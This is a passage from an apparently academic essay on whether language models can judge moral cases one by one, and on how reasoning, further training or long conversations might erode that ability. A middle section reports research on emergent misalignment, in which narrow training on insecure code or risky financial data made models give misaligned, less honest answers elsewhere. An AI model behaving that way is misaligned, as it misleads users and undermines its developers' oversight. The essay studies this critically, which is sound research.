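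*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026) also compares people with models, but it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its three models date from 2024. It gave business dilemmas to 300 managers and to the models, and varied details such as whether one of 50 workers facing redundancy had a name. When only irrelevant features changed, people and models were about equally consistent, scoring 0.86 and 0.87. These figures deserve little weight because, according to the preprint, the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, was chosen after seeing which value matched people's overall variation. The models varied much less than people at a lower temperature and more than people at a higher one. The preprint also dates one model version to January 2025, months after that version was reportedly used.

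It suggests that if naming a worker makes managers less willing to dismiss her, a believer in principles will see bias, while a particularist will see proper attention to a person. But particularists don't have to say this, because their view that any fact could matter in some case doesn't imply that whatever influences people matters in this one. A particularist can agree that the other 49 workers have names too, and that a manager who forgets this is judging badly.

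### Finding the relevant facts

In most of these tests, researchers have already picked out the important facts for the model. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for it. A real adviser has to notice that a promise was forced even when that fact is mixed in with irrelevant details, such as the weather. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) therefore presented models with cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, and compared the models' answers with those of ordinary people and professional philosophers.

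Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, have since run a larger test of this kind and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They generated 1,000 short cases and added emotional stories, unrelated conversations or irrelevant details to them. Some of the details would have mattered in other circumstances, like the fishmonger's knife. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. Eight models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added material. Several of these models already have successors.

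A program converted the features into rows of numbers and scored how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for the plain and cluttered versions of a case had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently didn't change the main ones. A far smaller model scored much lower, sometimes no higher than unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failures.

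But the test could miss the mistake that the fishmonger's knife is meant to reveal, because the score for a case is an average over all its features. Suppose a model lists ten features of the cluttered story. Nine match the plain version at 0.86, and the tenth is an imaginary threat that matches nothing better than 0.60. The average is 0.834, well within the range that counts as stable, but the imaginary threat could reverse the verdict on Clara's promise. The study didn't ask for verdicts or give the test to people. Kilov and colleagues note that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, since a model could be stable by giving bland answers that fit anything. Comparing unrelated cases partly guards against this, because a model that gave the same list every time would also score perfectly on those.

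Testing whether a model can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones requires making both kinds of change to the same cases and comparing the results. Suppose one model changes its verdict after 40% of relevant changes and 35% of irrelevant ones, while another does so after 30% and 5%. The first is more sensitive to context, but the second is much better at telling which context matters. A study that made only relevant changes would wrongly rank the first model higher.

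### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model can also choose the right verdict and give a good reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers had investigated whether models' justifications were the basis for their verdicts. This matters because we use people's reasons to predict what they will do next. If Clara's friend says she broke a promise only because someone threatened her, we expect her to keep the promises she makes freely.

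The reasoning a model writes before it answers doesn't reliably show whether it can tell relevant context from irrelevant context. Lee and colleagues examined the step-by-step reasoning in pairs where a model had first answered "no" twice. In the pairs that became consistent, 60.7% of the reasoning mentioned a duty, a moral principle or something similar, compared with 61.6% in the pairs that switched to "yes" twice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. The verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time when the models' reasoning included checking their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, and 76.2% of the time when it never did. Checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since difficult cases are likely to lead to both.

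A more direct test would change the reason and check whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model says that Clara needn't pay the robber because he threatened her with a knife. If he instead threatens to publish her private letters, the model should still excuse her. If we keep the knife but remove the threat, as when she owes money to a fishmonger who is holding one, the model should tell her to pay. If it excuses her there too, its first verdict probably didn't depend on the threat.

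## Does case-by-case judgment last under reflection and further training?

Suppose a language model excuses Clara from her promise to the robber, holds her to her promise to the fishmonger, and handles new exceptions equally well. Such reliable moral judgment across new cases, including reversal cases, is particularist competence if it doesn't rest on a stock of principles. The model may lose this competence through drift, which is a change over time toward treating a consideration as if it always counted the same way. It might start telling Clara that she has to keep a promise no matter whom she made it to.

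A model could lose its case-by-case judgment in at least three ways. It might settle on a general rule while explaining its verdicts. Its developers might change its judgment by training it further, perhaps for an unrelated purpose. Or a long run of ordinary cases in one conversation might lead it to overlook a later exception.

### Explaining and overlooking exceptions

Explaining things often helps people learn. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) suspected that it would hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions, because people look for broad patterns when they explain.

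In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, a feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation, and some irrelevant features. Half of the participants could sort every vehicle correctly by climate. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern in each round, so only the colours gave the right answer every time. After each guess, participants saw the correct answer and had seven seconds to study it. During this time, one group explained aloud why the vehicle might be a Dax or a Kez, and the other said whatever came to mind. Participants continued until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly in a round or reached the limit of fifteen rounds.

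When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never achieved a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers learned slightly faster, though this may have been chance. In later tests the explainers knew more than the others about which climate features went with which kind of vehicle, and less about the colours, so explaining hadn't simply distracted them.

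In the second experiment, another 164 participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. A name and a photograph identified each person. Age and personality also suggested who gave often, though this pattern could have exceptions. One group explained each person's behaviour while studying it, and the other expected to explain it later. The groups did about equally well when the pattern had no exceptions, but when it had some, the explainers made more mistakes, especially about the exceptional people, and were still doing worse on these in the fifth and last round.

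These are careful experiments, but their exceptions were arbitrary, like the past tense "went". Someone explaining why Clara's promise to the robber doesn't bind her would probably mention the threat, and that might make the exception easier to remember. The participants were also learning the exceptions for the first time. Explaining made this harder, but that doesn't show that people who have already mastered an exception will lose it by explaining their judgments.

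### Written reasoning in language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave three language models a version of the vehicle task, both with and without written reasoning before each guess. One feature matched the correct label for 80% of the vehicles, and a licence plate identified each vehicle individually. The models went through 240 lists of ten vehicles up to fifteen times each, with all their earlier guesses and the correct answers still in front of them. These are the average numbers of rounds they needed to learn a list:

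| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

After fifteen rounds, GPT-4o with written reasoning still classified only about eight vehicles in ten correctly, the same score it would have got by following the general pattern and ignoring every exception. But when the researchers firmly told the models to match licence plates, they did as well with reasoning as without it. The models could therefore learn the exceptions while reasoning, though they tended to use reasoning to look for a rule.

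All three models are now old, but newer kinds of model have had similar trouble. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could work out the hidden rules of four games. Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one special chess rule, models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their counterparts designed to reason at length scored below 25%.

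A third study is more relevant to moral principles, if Thakral is right that these are generics. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on default reasoning with generics such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75% when they answered immediately, written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 11% on average, though the effect varied a lot. Most of the 28 models either confused default conclusions with strictly logical ones or treated generics as if they had no exceptions. A model that treated "promises are binding" as having no exceptions would tell Clara to pay the robber.

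In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extra thinking helped models with questions where they had to look past the literal words to the social context. It hurt with some other questions, apparently because the models reasoned their way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. Moral exceptions often depend on social context, so extra thinking might help with them too.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, both with reasoning mode on and with it off or at its lowest setting. He took the majority of three answers for each scenario in each setting. He also asked the models which ethical theory they were applying.

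| Model | Verdicts that changed | Named theories that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed what the models said about their verdicts more often than it changed the verdicts. This is some evidence that brief reflection doesn't replace a model's judgments with a different morality. But Madur's prompt asked for a stated principle in both modes, so the models had to explain themselves either way. Claude also reasoned for an average of only 33 tokens, or pieces of words, compared with Qwen's 2,639, so its stability may partly reflect how little it reasoned. And Madur didn't decide which verdicts were correct, so we can't tell from his results whether the changes removed good exceptions. If only one of the hundred scenarios were a reversal case, a model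 could lose it by changing 1% of its verdicts.

One of Madur's results shows why greater consistency can be hard to interpret. In ten sets of three scenarios, he varied only the description of a person, such as their race, age or criminal history. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the description in three of the ten sets without reasoning, and in only one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. If race had influenced a verdict, ignoring it was an improvement. But a conviction for fraud may be a good reason not to make someone a charity's treasurer, so a model that stopped taking such facts into account would judge less wisely even though its verdicts were more consistent.

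Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily push a model towards a rule, either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, repeatedly wrote "but wait" and changed 26.9% of its verdicts after superficial edits, more than any other model they compared it with, which shows instability rather than drift. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analysed the reasons models gave in trolley problems. More capable models appealed more to duties when the two groups at risk were the same size, and more to outcomes when one group was larger. Their reasoning therefore didn't reduce every case to one theory, though a generalist could try to summarise the pattern in a principle about when numbers matter.

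### What further training can change

Further training changes a model's weights, while reasoning leaves them the same, so the effects of reasoning can end with the conversation. Developers often train a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as computer code or conversations with customers, and these may include no moral exceptions.

Further training can erase a learned exception, as the joke model shows. The model gives a funny remark to a grieving listener a value of 1 − w. Suppose it has learned the exception perfectly, so that w is 2 and the value is −1. Its designers then train it on new examples without any mourners, using the same step size and the same penalty for large weights (λ = 0.02) as before. The new examples do nothing to maintain the exception, and the penalty shrinks w by 0.4% at each step. After 173 steps w is below 1, so the model again gives jokes to mourners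 a positive value. Its verdicts on the new examples are perfect throughout, so the designers would see no sign of the change in them.

The exception can also disappear without a penalty if the model uses one weight for several purposes. Suppose w applies to all unhappy listeners, and the designers train the model on examples of football fans whose team has just lost and who would welcome a joke. This training will push w towards 0, and the model will then recommend jokes at funerals, although none of the new examples mentioned a funeral.

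Large networks use the same weights for many purposes, and narrow training can have broad effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The same paper describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers on a general test rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

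Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause in models' internal activity. They found that narrow training shifted this activity in similar directions for the training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The resulting misalignment was broad but uneven, and activity recorded before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would affect most. They also tried to avoid the misalignment by changing the training schedule, but found no schedule that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

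These results give reason to worry that new training could remove Clara's exception even if it has nothing to do with promises. But they aren't evidence of drift in the particularist's sense, in which a model comes to treat a reason that varies as constant. The researchers trained models on bad conduct and then measured bad conduct in general, and a model that recommends reckless investments hasn't made that mistake. Training can also have good broad effects. When DiSorbo and colleagues trained models on a few explained exceptions, the models gave better answers to new scenarios. To find out whether ordinary, well-meant training removes moral exceptions, researchers would have to test those exceptions.

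The work on Llama also suggests that this kind of loss might be reversible. The researchers took the direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty and used it to steer the misaligned model. Its honesty score rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than the original model's. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively, a large improvement but far from a full recovery. The narrow training evidently hadn't erased what the model had learned about honesty. A model that stopped excusing Clara might likewise still represent the fact that the robber had threatened her. This is only a guess, since honesty is a much broader trait than knowing when a threat cancels a promise.

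### Training a model on its own principles

A developer could also train away an exception while trying to make a model more principled. Suppose a model judges promises well, and its developers ask what principle it is following. It answers that people should keep their promises. This summary may agree with 99 of every 100 of the model's verdicts. The developers then use a program to rank the model's answers by how well they fit the principle, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The answer that excuses Clara ranks below the answer that tells her to pay. If the training works, the model follows its summary instead of the judgment that the summary was meant to describe.

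This is worse than a shortage of exceptions, which collecting more examples can help fix. If the principle "funny remarks are worth making" supplies the labels, every joke to a mourner is labeled +1, and more examples reinforce the mistake. Suppose the developers mix the two sources, so that the principle labels 60% of these jokes +1 and the model's earlier judgment labels the other 40% −1. The average label is then 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the exception is lost even without a penalty.

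A better principle, such as that people should keep their promises unless someone forced them to promise, would fix Clara's case, but if McDowell is right, it will go wrong in some other case, and the training will copy the error. A hedge such as "unless something defeats the reason" avoids the error, but the ranking program would need good moral judgment of its own to apply it.

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that a model rewarded for accurately describing its intentions before it carries out a task might come to favour intentions it can describe and justify quickly. It would then have an incentive to act on considerations that are easy to state, even though nobody had given it a false principle. An honest model that couldn't say why a joke was wrong for a particular mourner might learn to ignore whatever had made it hesitate. Ngo offers this as a hypothesis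 and doesn't report an experiment.

### Long conversations

A long conversation changes the context a model answers from, though not its weights. Suppose a user asks about forty ordinary promises, and the model answers each time that the promise is binding. The user then asks about the robber. The conversation now contains forty verdicts that a promise is binding and no exceptions, so a model that is good at continuing patterns may give the same verdict again. The user could also quote the earlier answers and demand consistency.

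The vehicle experiment offers a little evidence about this, because each list was one long conversation with up to 150 guesses. When GPT-4o answered directly, it used the growing record well and soon knew all the exceptions. When it reasoned first, it kept following the general pattern even though the record contained every correct answer. So a model doesn't necessarily forget exceptions as the record grows, but it may fail to use the ones on record. Liu and colleagues measured how fast models learned labels, so their experiment doesn't show how a model's moral outlook changes over weeks of use.

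People may drift in a related way. In *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a discussion of Ngo's essay, one reader suggests that people form general values as shortcuts. Someone who likes Bob and Alice may come to think of herself as liking people. This saves effort, but she may forget it was a shortcut, and the more she reasons in general terms, the more she cares about the general value for its own sake. Something similar might happen to a model that periodically replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space. It could easily summarize forty verdicts on particular cases as "We agreed that promises are binding" and leave out that nobody had asked about threats.

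Starting a new conversation would undo this kind of drift, unless developers had meanwhile trained the model on the old one. In that case, a temporary habit could become part of the model's weights.

### Why Anthropic prefers judgment to rules

Developers have to decide how far to rely on judgment that might drift. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company mostly chooses to cultivate Claude's judgment rather than have it follow clear rules and decision procedures, partly because rules may not cover every situation and partly because it considers Claude highly capable. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgment instead of a rigid checklist. Anthropic also tries to explain its reasoning, because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with it. When it announced the document,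 the company argued that to judge well in new situations, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways.

Anthropic still keeps some fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, that prohibit Claude from engaging in a few kinds of high-stakes behaviour. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic argues that such rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but accepts that they can also work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

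Anthropic says that it wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", so its approach still relies on principles, though it may sound like particularism. McKeever and Ridge could accept that, and so could O'Neill's Kantian. The hard constraints are absolute principles, but someone can use them as guides without thinking that they explain why acts are wrong. A particularist could support them, much as a former smoker refuses every cigarette, because making an exception for one very persuasive request might be a disastrous mistake. The constraints are worth having even if some exception would in theory be justified.

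Fixed rules also make drift easier to detect. Testers can ask for help with a biological weapon in a thousand ways and count the refusals. Testing whether a model still judges promises well is harder, because someone has to use judgment to decide the right answer in each case. But writing a rule down doesn't protect it from further training, which can change the weights that lead the model to obey it.

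According to Azar, Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to create examples and to rank responses. The model could therefore learn what the document says instead of the judgment behind it. The document reduces that risk by giving reasons and asking for "holistic judgments", whereas a bare list of verdicts could lead the model to match cases to the list. DiSorbo and colleagues found that GPT-4o learned much more from explained answers than from a bare yes or no, which suggests that this approach is sensible. Their results don't show how well it preserves exceptions the explanations don't mention.

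### Does reflection favour simple principles?

A thoughtful mind might simplify its values even without being trained to. Ngo uses the term value systematization for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs when they treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's theory. In Ngo's account, simplicity favours a few broad values, while what he calls conservatism favours keeping the values one already has.

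His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to see honesty, kindness and promise-keeping as ways of promoting welfare. This answers questions that their earlier values left open, such as what to do when honesty and kindness conflict, but it also commits them to some conclusions that most people find very hard to believe.

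Systematization can leave some exceptions in place. A utilitarian can excuse Clara because paying robbers encourages robbery. The judgments most at risk are those the new principle can't explain, such as the judgment that you should keep a promise to a dead friend when nobody would benefit. Ngo also describes how training might remove these. Once most of an agent's values have merged into one, any value left over is complicated by comparison, so discarding it makes the whole much simpler.

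Ngo doesn't think this has to happen, and he warns against generalizing from human morality. People seem to have an unusually strong urge to systematize their moral values but hardly any to systematize their tastes in food. AI systems may systematize less than people, partly because artificial networks can be much larger than brains and have less need to conserve capacity. Training also tends to change a network's values slowly.

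Some evidence about people fits Ngo's picture. Another reader in the discussion quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about disgusting or disrespectful acts that harmed nobody. University students in Philadelphia readily justified their verdicts, usually by asking whether anyone had been hurt. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often puzzled that he wanted a justification. Of his twelve groups, only the students had a majority (73%) who tolerated the most notorious of these acts. People who are used to justifying themselves may rely more on a single principle. But the groups differed in many other ways, and it isn't obvious that the students had lost anything. If disgust is no reason to condemn a harmless act, reflection had corrected a mistake.

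A particularist can reply that reflection also reveals exceptions. The same discussion includes the chess player Josh Waitzkin's description of how he learned the game. Beginners memorise a value for each piece, then find as they improve that these values depend on the rest of the board. For example, a knight tends to work better than a bishop alongside a queen, but worse alongside a rook. Experts learn principles about exceptions to other principles, and eventually stop thinking about most of them. Similarly, moral philosophers who think hard about a plausible principle usually come up with counterexamples.

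The comparison with chess helps particularists, but chess players who simplify too much find out by losing games. People making moral judgments seldom get such clear feedback, as the research on clinical prediction showed. Someone who reflects on promises may discover that a promise made under threat doesn't bind, or may decide that promises always bind and never learn that this was wrong.

Ngo's strongest argument is that conflicts between values have no well-defined answer until we systematize them. If two rules sometimes clash and we have no procedure for deciding between them, he thinks there is no fact about which should win. McDowell would deny this. On his view, the woman who missed the party to comfort her friend knew which concern mattered more that evening, although she had no procedure for ranking them. An unresolved conflict is a reason to look for a broader principle only for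 someone who already accepts Ngo's view over McDowell's. Ngo's argument therefore can't show that reflection would force a wise particularist to abandon case-by-case judgment.

Whether an AI system keeps judging case by case may depend largely on what its training rewards. If developers reward short justifications and uniform answers, reflection will probably lead the system to simple principles, but if they reward finding the fact that distinguishes two similar cases, reflection may lead it to more exceptions.

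### How to measure drift

None of these experiments on reasoning and further training tracked whether a model that at first judged a set of moral reversal cases correctly continued to do so. Researchers have begun to study the underlying problem with simpler material. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) introduces a task in which a learner has to infer an order and also memorise exceptions to it. If A ranks above B and B above C, the learner should normally conclude that A ranks above C, but some pairs break this rule. The paper argues that researchers need more tasks that contain exceptions but are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

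A moral version could use 1,000 cases, 10 of them reversal cases, and test a model before and after each round of further training. Researchers could also run the test before and after the model explains its principles, or at the beginning and end of a long conversation. They would have to report the reversal cases separately, because the overall score would hardly change if the model began getting all 10 wrong. They would also have to include cases like the fishmonger's knife to detect whether the model had begun excusing everyone.
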